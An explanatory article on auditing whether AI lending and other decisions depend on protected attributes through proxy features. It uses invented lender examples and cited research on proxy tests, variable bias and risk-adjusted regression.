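# Checking that AI decisions do not use a forbidden attribute when the permitted features are proxies for it

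## What it means for a decision to ignore an attribute

Banks, employers and hospitals use statistical models to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a place in a treatment programme. The models learn from past cases which features of a person go with which results, then apply those patterns to new people. Many countries forbid these decisions to depend on certain characteristics, which lawyers call protected attributes. In American lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covered sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

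An organisation facing a complaint under such a law has two natural replies: that its model does not take the attribute as an input, and that any difference between groups disappears among people with the same income, test score or diagnosis. These can both be true of a model that favours men because it indirectly identifies them from other features.

The protected attribute, A, is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. The permitted features, X, are the inputs that the decision-maker may use. The decision, D, is either approve or refuse.

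### Equal overall, unequal at every income

Suppose an invented lender receives 200 applications, 100 from men and 100 from women, and reads each applicant's income and sex. Its records look like this:

| Income | Men applying | Men approved | Women applying | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 36 (45%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| High | 20 | 14 (70%) | 80 | 44 (55%) |
| All | 100 | 50 (50%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

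Half of the men and half of the women get a loan, yet the men's approval rate is 15 percentage points higher at each income level. A group's overall rate is the average of its rates at each income level, weighted by how many of its members are at that level. Most of the men are in the low-income row, where approval is harder to get, and most of the women are in the high-income row, so the women's higher incomes cancel out their lower chances at any given income. A pattern that holds in every subgroup can vanish or reverse when the subgroups are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar table with three income levels, in which the men's approval rate is 20 points higher at every level and both sexes again have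 an overall rate of 50%.

The bottom row and the rows above it correspond to two standard definitions. *Demographic parity* holds when the decision is statistically independent of the attribute:

P(D = approve | A = 1) = P(D = approve | A = 0)

The lender meets this. *Conditional demographic parity* is the same equality among people who share the same permitted features:

P(D = approve | A = 1, X = x) = P(D = approve | A = 0, X = x), for every value x that occurs in both groups

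Here X is income, and the lender fails at both levels. When the decision is an amount, such as the size of a loan, independence requires the whole distribution of amounts to be the same in both groups, not just the average. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore compare full distributions, whereas most earlier measures compared averages.

According to Ghassemi and colleagues, the 15-point gap in their table shows that the lender discriminates against women, provided that applicants within an income level are equally qualified. But the men on low incomes might have fewer debts than the women. The definition also lets its user choose which features go into the comparison, and a different choice can change the verdict on the same lender.

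### Deleting the attribute

The obvious remedy is to remove sex from the inputs, a policy computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*. Sometimes it works as hoped. Say the lender trains a new model to reproduce its old approval rates and gives it only income. The old records contain 42 approvals among the 100 low-income applicants and 58 among the 100 high-income applicants, so the new model approves 42% and 58% of them, regardless of sex. This removes the gap between men and women within each income level, but it also ends demographic parity. Because more of the women have high incomes, about 55% of women now get a loan, against 45% of men. When men's and women's incomes differ this much, a lender whose approval rate rises with income cannot satisfy both definitions.

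The lender now adds a feature, the loyalty card that each applicant carries. Of the men, 90% carry card M and 10% carry card W. For women the proportions are reversed, and the split is the same at both income levels. The card has nothing to do with repaying loans, but in the old records card M holders got loans more often because most of them were men. On low incomes, about 45% of them got a loan, against 35% of card W holders. On high incomes, the figures were about 65% and 55%. A model trained on these records picks up the ten-point difference between cards. The share of men with card M is 80 points higher than the share of women, so men come out 8 points ahead at each income level (80% of ten points). More than half of the original 15-point gap has returned, even though sex is not an input. If the cards had matched sex perfectly, the whole gap would have returned.

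The card is a *proxy*, which is a permitted feature, or combination of features, that carries information about A. The definition includes combinations because features that each reveal a little about a person's group can together reveal a lot.

England's 2020 exam grades are a well-known case of a neutral-looking input with an unequal effect. The pandemic had stopped the A-levels, the exams that decide university places, so the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to predict grades, drawing on past results at each pupil's school. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, reports that the algorithm raised predicted grades at small private schools and lowered them at larger state schools, which have historically taught a larger share of Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils. A strong pupil at a weak school could score no better than earlier pupils there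 had, and minority pupils lost out disproportionately. After a public outcry, the authorities raised marks towards the teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues argue that this fixed the technical fault but not the inequalities that had held those schools back.

A lender could avoid much of this by restricting its model to a few features that everyone accepts as legitimate. That achieves conditional parity on those features, as Ghassemi and colleagues point out, but the model's predictions may then be unacceptably poor. Lenders are therefore under steady pressure to add features, any of which may carry some information about A.

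### Four claims in one sentence

"The model does not use A" can therefore mean several things, and each calls for its own kind of test.

1. A is not an input. Reading the list of inputs settles this. An outsider who cannot see the list can change A, or obvious signs of it, in test applications and watch whether the answer moves.
2. No permitted feature stands in for A. Proxy screens address this, typically by trying to predict A from X.
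3. No gap between groups remains among people with the same X. This is conditional demographic parity, and tests of conditional independence address it.
4. The decision would have been the same had the person belonged to the other group. Counterfactual tests address this, and they need an account of what else in the person's file would have been different.

A checker can also test whether a score means the same thing in each group and track how accepted applicants fare later. These checks help show whether a gap between groups, or the lack of one, reflects how the lender treats people or only how they were measured.

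The loyalty-card lender can truthfully report that sex is not an input and that no gap remains between men and women with the same income and the same card. The second fact follows from the first, because a model that uses only income and card must treat two people alike when both match. When a checker holds every input fixed, the absence of a gap adds no evidence beyond the fact that A is not an input, and there would be no gap even if one input were a near-perfect copy of A. The comparison becomes informative when the checker holds fixed fewer features than the model uses, when loan officers can overrule the model, or when nobody outside the company knows what the inputs are.

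A lender can also close a gap by using the attribute. The original lender could read each applicant's sex and raise women's approval rates by 15 points at both income levels. Conditional parity would then hold, even though A would be an input. The CFPB worries that creditors who fear liability for unequal results will do this kind of thing, taking prohibited characteristics into account when they design their policies.

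A feature can be a stronger or weaker proxy for A. In the loan table, income is a strong proxy for sex, because someone who guessed "man" for every low-income applicant and "woman" for every high-income one would be right 160 times out of 200. Few people would conclude that a lender must not look at income, so a feature can fail a proxy screen and still belong in the model. The checker needs some further reason for treating income differently from a loyalty card.

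The counterfactual claim can fail even when the lender has done nothing unusual. Suppose a woman's employer pays her less than it would pay a man for the same work. The model uses her income and rejects her application, just as it would reject a man with the same income. Had she been a man, she would have earned more and might have got the loan. People disagree about whether this counts against the lender, which did not set her pay, but the lender still cannot promise that her sex made no difference to the result.

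### Treatment and impact in law

American law separates *disparate treatment*, treating someone differently because of the attribute, from *disparate impact*, applying a neutral-looking policy that falls harder on one group and has no legitimate rationale. EU law similarly separates direct discrimination from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage and, as Wachter and colleagues stress, the decision-maker has to justify it. By late 2026 the US federal government had largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 made it policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then removed the "effects test" from its lending rule, so a neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention" of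 helping or harming people on protected grounds. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Venable in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In employment, the Justice Department declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional in June 2026. In housing, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to remove its own disparate-impact rules and leave the question to the courts. These actions do not repeal any statute, and private and state-law claims survive the Justice Department's opinion, as the National Law Review notes in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders went to court to block in September, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to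 block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's rule on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. A lending model may therefore comply with the federal credit rule and still be open to challenge under a state's law.

### The lender's score

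Two income bands are enough for the definitions above, but later checks need a finer measure, so the invented lender also has a credit score for each applicant. Two unnamed groups replace men and women. Group 1 (A = 1) has higher recorded scores than group 0 (A = 0).

The lender wants to know each applicant's true qualification, Q, which is roughly how able and willing the person is to repay. Nobody observes Q directly. The lender has the recorded score, S, which is a measurement of Q and one of the permitted features in X. Some time after approving an applicant, the lender learns the outcome, Y, which is whether the borrower repays.

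The true gap, μ, is the average difference in Q between group 1 and group 0. It is 0.5 points on the score's scale unless stated otherwise. The measurement bias, δ, is the amount by which the score overstates group 1 relative to equally qualified members of group 0. The average gap in recorded scores is μ + δ. If δ were 0.2, the lender would see a gap of 0.7 and could not tell from the scores alone that only 0.5 of it was real.

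Scores also contain noise, such as a repayment that the credit bureau recorded late. The reliability, r, is the share of the variance in scores within a group that reflects true qualification. Here r is 0.8, so noise accounts for the other fifth.

The weight on qualification, β, measures how much the decision depends on Q, through whatever evidence of Q the lender has. The direct effect, α, measures how much the decision depends on the attribute itself. If the lender favours group 1 over equally qualified members of group 0, α is positive. A checker has to work out α from only A, X, D and some of the Y's.

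## Finding which permitted features stand in for the attribute

A checker who wants to screen a model's inputs and treat income differently from the loyalty card has to decide what makes a feature a proxy. Features like these two count as proxies under some definitions in use but not others.

### What counts as a proxy

The loosest definition, used so far, counts any feature associated with A as a proxy. This includes income, the card and almost anything else a lender records. Tschantz (2022) surveyed the definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and found this one both broad and inconsistent, because the result depends on whose data the checker uses. A feature might have no link to race across the world, a strong link in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta.

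How well a feature stands in for A also depends on the other inputs. The language people speak at home is a much better predictor of whether they are immigrants when the country they live in is also known. In the extreme case, two features that are each useless for predicting A determine it exactly when combined. For example, if A is 0 or 1, one feature could be a fair coin toss for each applicant, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the other could record whether the toss matches A.

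A stricter definition also requires the feature to influence the model's output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank that knows each applicant's postcode, which is either mostly white or mostly Black, and how keen they are to borrow, which is unrelated to race. The bank accepts keen applicants from the white postcodes and refuses keen applicants from the Black ones. To hide this, it does the reverse with lukewarm applicants, who would probably turn a loan down anyway. If half of each group is keen, the approval rates match and demographic parity holds, but the model still uses postcode as a proxy for race in its decisions.

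Approval rates cannot reveal this bank's use of a proxy, so Datta and colleagues analyze the model's code. They take each intermediate calculation, such as whether the applicant's postcode is one of the Black postcodes, and measure how strongly its result is associated with A. They then measure its influence, which is how often the decision would change if they replaced the result with that of another person picked at random. They count a calculation as a proxy use if both measures exceed chosen thresholds. Someone then has to judge whether the use is acceptable, because a business need may excuse it.

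Their measure of association requires the calculation to predict the forbidden attribute A, and A to predict the calculation. Without the second condition, almost any detailed input would count as a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women. You can tell a user's sex from their locker number, but you can't tell their locker number from their sex, so the locker room is a proxy under this definition and the locker number is not. A model could still work out the room from the number, but the method would flag that step.

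A proxy can also be a combination of many inputs. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) searched for such proxies in models that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They trained one to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The input most closely associated with a community's racial make-up had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, while a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85. Checking inputs one at a time would therefore have underestimated how closely the inputs were associated with race.

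Neither definition separates income from the loyalty card, because the lender's model uses both. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites a definition from researchers at the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only through its link with A. The checker applies this definition by looking within one group at a time. Among men in the lender's old records, holders of the two cards had the same approval rate. The same was true among women, so the card predicted approvals only by indicating sex. Income predicted approvals within each sex, so it is not a proxy under this definition.

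Tschantz gives a medical example that divides the definitions in the same way. The result of a test for the sickle-cell gene variant is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia will rely heavily on it. The test result therefore meets both the association and influence criteria for a proxy for race. But it predicts the disease directly, so calling its use proxy discrimination would be odd.

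Sharma objects that the Federal Reserve definition makes the verdict depend on one particular outcome and excludes any feature with some predictive value of its own. A feature that identified women almost perfectly would not count as a proxy if it also helped slightly, in its own right, to predict repayment. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz allow for such mixed cases by asking whether a feature's usefulness comes at least partly from its link with the group. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that the case for calling something proxy discrimination gets stronger as more of these conditions hold. A checker can therefore start with features that reveal the forbidden attribute and then ask how much of their usefulness comes from doing so.

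### Searching for pockets of one group

Lenders often sort features into green, yellow and red lists by their correlation with a protected group, according to interviews that Sharma cites, but regulators have not told them which cutoffs to use. In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test with an explicit threshold. Sharma works at Upstart, which runs an AI lending marketplace, funded the research and has patent applications pending on the method.

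The test looks for the most revealing part of a feature, because a flexible model can exploit one telling value even if the feature as a whole says little about the group. The checker divides the feature's values into regions, for example by sorting applicants from lowest to highest and cutting them into tenths. In each region the checker works out what share of people belong to the group, then compares the highest share with a threshold:

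T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

Here p is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the required strength of evidence, which is how many times as common a region must be among the group's members as among everyone else. The formula is Bayes' rule. Before anyone looks at the feature, the odds that an applicant belongs to the group are p to 1 − p. Learning that the applicant falls in a region B times as common among members multiplies those odds by B.

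When B = 19, T is 9.5/10, or 0.95, for a group that makes up half of the applicants, and 0.57/1.54, or about 0.37, for a group that makes up 3%. If the checker used 0.95 for both, the test would flag a region only if it were about 614 times as common among the small group's members as among other applicants, so it would nearly always miss proxies for small groups.

Correlation misses pockets because it measures a straight-line trend. If a group's members cluster around the middle of a feature's range, their average is about the same as everyone else's, and the correlation is close to zero. Sharma simulated a group that made up a fifth of the population but 91% of the people in one tenth of a feature's range. The correlation was 0.02. The test measured the peak at 86%, above its threshold of 83%. (It came out below 91% because a pocket that straddles two regions gets diluted in both.)

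Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the group, and it can pick up patterns that are not straight lines. But it averages over the whole population, so a telling value that few people have hardly registers. Sharma's results on a standard set of American census records show the effect:

| Value of a feature | Group | Share of people with that value who are in the group | Mutual information | Flagged at B = 19 |
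|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married to a civilian | Men | 89% | 0.101 | No |
| Works in a private household | Women | 94% | 0.004 | Yes |
| From the United States | Asian or Pacific Islander | 1% | 0.035 | No |
| From China | Asian or Pacific Islander | 98% | 0.008 | Yes |

Coming from the United States scores higher than coming from China because it makes membership *less* likely for a very large number of people.

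For the invented lender, again with B = 19, card M and low income each pass the test because men make up 90% of card M holders and 80% of low-income applicants, both below 0.95. Card M passes even though it brought back more than half of the gap between men and women. The two features fail in combination, since 72 of the 74 applicants with both a low income and card M (97%) are men. Sharma's test covers only single features, and Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass and still reveal the group jointly. Passing the test also does not make a feature safe to hold fixed when comparing groups, since controlling for the wrong feature can hide a real difference (included-variable bias).

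Choosing B is a policy decision. In this example, any B above 4 and up to 9 would flag the card but not income, though that range is specific to these numbers. Sharma suggests setting B by considering features that people already accept despite group differences, such as credit scores. This gives the checker a reference point, but it also makes B depend on existing practice.

Errors in the group labels weaken the test. Lenders rarely have applicants' race on file, so they estimate it, typically from surname and address. Suppose that the groups are equal in size and the estimated probability of membership averages 0.9 for real members and 0.1 for everyone else. A region that is really 95% one group then appears to be 86%, and the test misses it. The checker can lower the threshold to 0.86 to compensate, but this works only if the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. Errors for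 postcodes are related, because the estimate used the address. Small samples have the opposite effect, because the highest of many noisy shares tends to be too high. Sharma therefore recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

### How a feature borrows weight from the attribute

A feature can do a legitimate job and stand in for A at the same time. Let Y, for the moment, be the amount a borrower repays, and suppose that it follows

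Y = 1·X + 0.5·A + noise

Suppose each unit of X adds 1 to the expected repayment, and belonging to group 1 adds 0.5. Suppose also that the share of applicants in group 1 rises by 0.3 with each unit of X.

The lender now fits a linear model without A. One more unit of X directly raises an applicant's expected outcome by 1. It also means the applicant is more likely to be in group 1, which adds another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The model can't separate the two effects, so it gives X a weight of 1.15, of which 0.15 comes from X acting as a proxy for A. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias.

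A checker can measure how much a permitted feature X stands in for the forbidden attribute A by fitting a model of the outcome Y twice, with and without A, and comparing the weights on X. The US Federal Trade Commission discussed proxies in these terms in 2007, and the economists Pope and Sydnor built a framework on the idea in 2011. The comparison becomes unreliable when inputs are near-copies of each other. Tschantz considers two inputs that predict the outcome equally well. Ridge regression, a common method that tends to spread weight across inputs, gives a weight of 1 to either input alone but 0.5 to each when it has both, so whichever input the checker starts with will look like a proxy for the other.

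The usual calculation of statistical error can also hide a shift in the weights. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, fitted the prices that 34 car insurers quoted in Illinois, once with race and once without, and compared the weights. The standard formula treats the two fits as independent, but both use the same prices, so their errors are correlated and the formula overstates the uncertainty about the difference. The standard formula flagged none of the insurers. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 and exceeded the threshold for a substantial shift for 16. The data described zip codes rather than individual drivers, and the racial labels were estimates, so Huang and Hooker present the figures as an illustration rather than a conclusion about any insurer.

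The result of the check depends on whether the checker fits real outcomes or the model's own output. Suppose the lender's model scores everyone at 1.15·X. If a checker fits those scores to X, the weight is 1.15, and adding the forbidden attribute A changes nothing because X already explains the scores completely. The 0.15 that X borrows from A shows up only in a fit to the real outcomes, Y. A shift in quoted prices, as in Illinois, is instead evidence that the prices depend on the group, on factors the checker left out, or nonlinearly on the listed factors.

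### Averaging the attribute out

Pope and Sydnor's remedy is to include A when training the model. The fit then gives X its own weight of 1 and A a weight of 0.5. When scoring applicants, the lender replaces each person's actual group with the population average. If half of the applicants are in group 1, every applicant's score is X + 0.25.

In 2022 Lindholm and colleagues brought the same idea to insurance, in a form that works for models of any shape. As *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) explains, leaving A out amounts to inferring it. A model without A predicts

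Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · P(A = a | X = x)

which is an average of the two groups' predictions, weighted by the chance that someone with features x belongs to each group. Lindholm and colleagues replace those chances with fixed weights:

Σₐ E[Y | X = x, A = a] · P*(a)

Here P*(a) is typically each group's share of all customers, so the weights no longer depend on a person's features. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two formulas give the same result when A adds no information about Y once X is known.

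Suppose the invented lender applies this method to its old approvals, using income, card and sex. The card gets no weight, since it mattered only as a sign of sex. Averaging the men's and women's old approval rates at each income level gives 37.5% for low incomes and 62.5% for high incomes. The earlier model, which used only income, approved 42% and 58%. It approved more low-income applicants because low income was partly a sign of being a man, and the old decisions favoured men. Removing this effect raises women's overall approval rate to 57.5% and lowers men's to 42.5%. The gap in women's favour grows from about 10 points to 15, so removing the proxying moves this lender further from demographic parity.

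The method also requires the lender to know A during training, which it often does not. The law on using A in training is unsettled, as Sharma notes of similar methods. The method also makes predictions less accurate. In the linear example, the averaged score is 0.25 too low for members of group 1 and 0.25 too high for members of group 0.

When an insurer makes errors like these, some customers pay less than they cost and others make up the difference. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, try to avoid such cross-subsidies. They also include A when modelling losses. They then make the smallest change to the model's probabilities that keeps expected losses the same and stops a small change in A from affecting the price. When the law protects several attributes, there may be no solution, in which case they solve for each attribute separately and blend the results.

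Sharma adjusts a flagged feature instead of the whole model. It shifts the feature's values, using a correction based on the applicant's other features, until no region is too concentrated. In a test on Californian census data, education level revealed membership of one racial group. Dropping education level lowered an income model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random lower earner) from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting it instead avoided between about half and nearly all of that loss, depending on the strength of the correction. Because the correction works on one feature at a time, combinations of features can still reveal the group.

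### Importance rankings that change between training runs

Checkers often use importance scores to find which inputs a model relies on. The most widely used method, SHAP, divides each prediction among the inputs and ranks them by the average size of their shares. If postcode ranks near the bottom, a checker may conclude that the model makes little use of it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful to each model and stable across training runs when features are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information. If two such features are about equally useful, some models will rely on one and some on the other, with almost the same accuracy. The result depends on the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training, and if the two features are evenly matched, either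 is equally likely to rank higher.

Caraker and colleagues found that 68% of 77 public datasets had at least one unstable pair, meaning two correlated features whose order of importance changed in more than a tenth of training runs. They also simulated 10,000 loan applications with five related income features, such as salary and bonus. Of the applicants refused, 43% would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. But correlation alone does not make a pair unstable. Real data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, had no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history were strongly correlated there, but age mattered about three times as much.

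A feature ranking from one model can describe that model correctly, which is useful if the lender uses that model, but it is weak evidence about the lender's method or the next version. Caraker and colleagues imagine a lender's model in which postcode ranks third. After retraining on the same data, postcode drops to eighth and income takes third place. An auditor who sees the first model suspects proxy discrimination and one who sees the second does not, although the models differ only in their random seed. A low rank for postcode also does little to rule out proxy discrimination when a correlated feature ranks near the top, since that feature may carry much of the same information about race.

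Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their scores, which brought flips below 1% in their simulations. Real data can require more models. For two nearly identical tumour measurements in a breast-cancer dataset, averages of 25 models still ranked the two in different orders 30% of the time. There were no flips with averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so they had just one such average and no other to compare it with.

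When two features are equally important, their averaged scores tie, so a proxy auditor knows to examine the pair together. Even a stable ranking doesn't show why a feature matters. Postcode could rank highly because it stands in for the forbidden attribute A or because it has predictive value of its own. To distinguish these, the auditor has to fit outcomes with and without A. An auditor who can query the model can also change the postcode and see whether the decision changes, as experimenters do with names and dialects in language models.

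## Choosing which features to hold fixed

A checker who cannot query the lender's model can still use the lender's records, usually by comparing applicants from different groups who match on certain features and looking for a remaining gap in approvals. The result depends on which features the checker matches on. Matching on every model input other than the forbidden attribute A guarantees a pass for any model that does not take A as an input.

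### A test that no such model can fail

Suppose a model sees only the permitted features, X. Its decision is then some function f of X and perhaps of a random draw, U, which has nothing to do with the applicant:

D = f(X, U)

P(D = approve | A = a, X = x) = P(f(x, U) = approve)

The right-hand side does not contain a, so it is the same for both groups. D is therefore independent of A given X for any f.

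A lender might approve everyone in the north of a town and refuse everyone in the south. If 90% of group 1 live in the north and 90% of group 0 live in the south, the lender approves 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0. But a checker who compares people with the same postcode finds no gap between the groups, because everyone in the north got a loan and nobody in the south did. The checker would find the same thing if the lender had drawn the line to keep group 0 out. Only a failed check would be informative here, because it would mean that the decisions depended on something missing from the list of inputs.

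At the other extreme, the checker holds nothing fixed and compares overall approval rates, which is a test of demographic parity. A common version in American hiring is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* argues that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that such a crude test will often flag practices that need no further scrutiny and miss others that do.

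Most checks fall somewhere in between. The lender with the loyalty card, whose model used only income and the card, gets three different verdicts from three sets of controls:

| Features held fixed | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|
| None | Women ahead by about 4.5 points |
| Income | Men ahead by 8 points |
| Income and card | None |

Women are ahead overall because their incomes are higher, but men are ahead at each income level because of card M. If income affects repayment and the card does not, the second row describes how the lender treats equally qualified men and women.

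### Controlling for too little and too much

The first row is wrong because it leaves out income. This is *omitted-variable bias*, which can create a false gap or hide a real one. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of loan officers who look at an applicant's payment history. If payment history is correlated with race but missing from the data, a regression will attribute its effect to race and suggest discrimination where there is none. Since no dataset records everything relevant to a decision, some bias of this kind is almost always present.

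Controlling for every available feature produces the error in the third row, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres named *included-variable bias*. He explained it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. Duke Power had required a high-school diploma for promotion since 1955. Far fewer of its Black employees had one, and the Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance. The Court held that good intent "does not redeem" requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to job ability (quoted in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability Sources*).

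Ayres imagined a statistician who tests an employer that requires a diploma for racial discrimination, and controls for whether each person has one. The racial gap would shrink, perhaps to nothing. But the plaintiffs were complaining about the diploma requirement itself, and if their complaint were true, we would expect the gap to shrink in this way.

A later version of the paper by Jung and colleagues, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns the case into a small model. Employees without a diploma never get promoted. Those with one get promoted with a probability equal to their experience rank, which runs from 0 (newest) to 1 (longest-serving). Half of the employees are Black, and half have a diploma. Experience is unrelated to both, and ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma.

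Say ρ is −0.4. Then 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma. The average rank is 0.5, so the company promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees. If the statistician compares people with equal experience, the average gap is 20 points, or ρ/2. If the statistician also holds the diploma fixed, the gap is zero. More data would not help, because the second regression already describes the company's decisions perfectly, but it measures the gap only between employees who match on both experience and diploma.

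Jung and colleagues point out that included-variable bias can also hide deliberate discrimination. Under the American practice of *redlining*, lenders refused mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods. A regression that controls for neighbourhood would show no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate by race.

The standard statistical test of disparate treatment, which researchers call a "kitchen-sink" regression, controls for every recorded feature except obvious stand-ins for the protected attribute. It treats any remaining gap between groups as a sign of intent. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, observe that a researcher who adds a feature implicitly accepts it as free of racial motivation, and they think researchers often accept too many features.

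Some features are hard to classify. Postcodes in a segregated city are a proxy for race, but they might also be legitimately relevant to a loan, for example by helping to predict how well the house will hold its value. Leaving them out risks omitted-variable bias, while including them risks included-variable bias. As a compromise, Ayres proposed in 2010 including the doubtful features but capping their weights at a level the decision-maker can justify. Jung and colleagues reply that choosing and defending a cap is hard in practice.

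### Holding risk fixed instead of features

Jung and colleagues propose an alternative, *risk-adjusted regression*, in which a feature counts only to the extent that it helps predict the outcome the decision-maker is supposed to care about. For the invented lender, the method has three steps.

1. Estimate each applicant's chance of repaying if given a loan, using all the data, including A. The lender only knows the outcomes of people it approved, so the checker fits the model to them and applies it to everyone. This assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with the same recorded features.
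2. Compare the approval rates of people in different groups with the same estimated chance. In the simplest version, the checker fits D = c + g·A + h·R, where R is the estimated chance of repayment and g is the gap between equally risky applicants.
3. Work out how wrong the estimates in step 1 would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose that 70% of low-income applicants and 90% of high-income applicants would repay, regardless of sex or loyalty card. R then depends only on income, so the checker does not have to decide whether the card is a legitimate control, and the comparison gives the 8-point gap. If card M holders repaid slightly more often than others, R would be slightly higher for them, and the method would treat only that much of the lender's preference for card M as justified.

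Jung and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 10 million police stops, based on real records, in which the chance that an officer frisked someone depended on the recorded circumstances but not on race. Because the officers gave weight to circumstances that did not indicate a weapon, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians, as for white pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed. (The odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk.) A kitchen-sink regression on a sample of 100,000 stops found similar frisk rates in all three groups. This result correctly reflected the absence of a direct effect of race, but it missed almost all of the unjustified burden. The risk-adjusted regression came very close to the true figures, though it had the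 advantage of records that contained nearly everything the risk depended on.

The first step includes A, which may seem odd in a test for discrimination. Jung and colleagues justify this with the example of reoffending. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a model that ignores sex overestimates women's risk. A court that treats women like men with the same estimated risk therefore treats them more harshly than their real risk warrants.

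But including A can also excuse a lender that uses A. Take the earlier example in which the expected repayment was X + 0.5·A and the lender, without access to A, scored everyone at 1.15·X. The size of the gap depends on how the checker estimates repayment:

| Lender's score | Gap if the estimate includes A | Gap if the estimate leaves out A |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15·X | Group 1 scores 0.575 lower | None |
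| X + 0.5·A | None | Group 1 scores 0.5 higher |

The lender in the second row openly adds half a point for membership of group 1, yet it passes when the checker's estimate includes A. Economists call this use of someone's group as evidence about the individual *statistical discrimination*, and Grossman and colleagues warn that including protected features in the estimate can mask it. The lender in the first row fails the same check because it ignores group membership, as the law requires. A checker can run the analysis with and without A, and should worry if the results differ.

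A checker also needs a risk estimate that does not come from the lender. If the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold and the checker uses that score as R, the decision is a function of R. The proof at the start of this section then applies with R in place of X, and the lender passes automatically.

### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by the New York Police Department between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped only if they believe the person is armed, so a frisk has a clear purpose, and its result is recorded. The researchers used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to estimate the risk that a person was carrying a weapon, then applied the estimates to about 1.2 million stops in 2010 and 2011.

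Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The 2019 version of the paper gives these odds of a frisk relative to white pedestrians:

| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| Every recorded feature | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | About 2 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

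If someone has a 44% chance of being frisked, multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises that chance to about 49%, and doubling the odds raises it to about 61%.

The kitchen-sink regression gave the smallest gap because it controlled for features such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some races but which did little to predict whether a person had a weapon. The researchers had already left out hair and eye colour as obvious proxies for race, but that was not enough. The risk-adjusted gap was larger than the raw one because the white people whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed. The model estimated that 2.7% of them carried a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people stopped.

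The later version measures the gaps in percentage points and repeats the analysis with race left out of the risk estimates. The estimates hardly changed, so the two ways of treating A do not conflict here, unlike in the lending example. At every level of risk, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic people substantially more often than white people.

A single figure for the gap between two groups can mislead when the direction of the gap depends on risk. In the 2019 analysis, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true for high-risk people. Which group fared worse overall depends on how much weight each risk level gets, and Jung and colleagues say that disparate-impact law has not settled how to average across risk levels.

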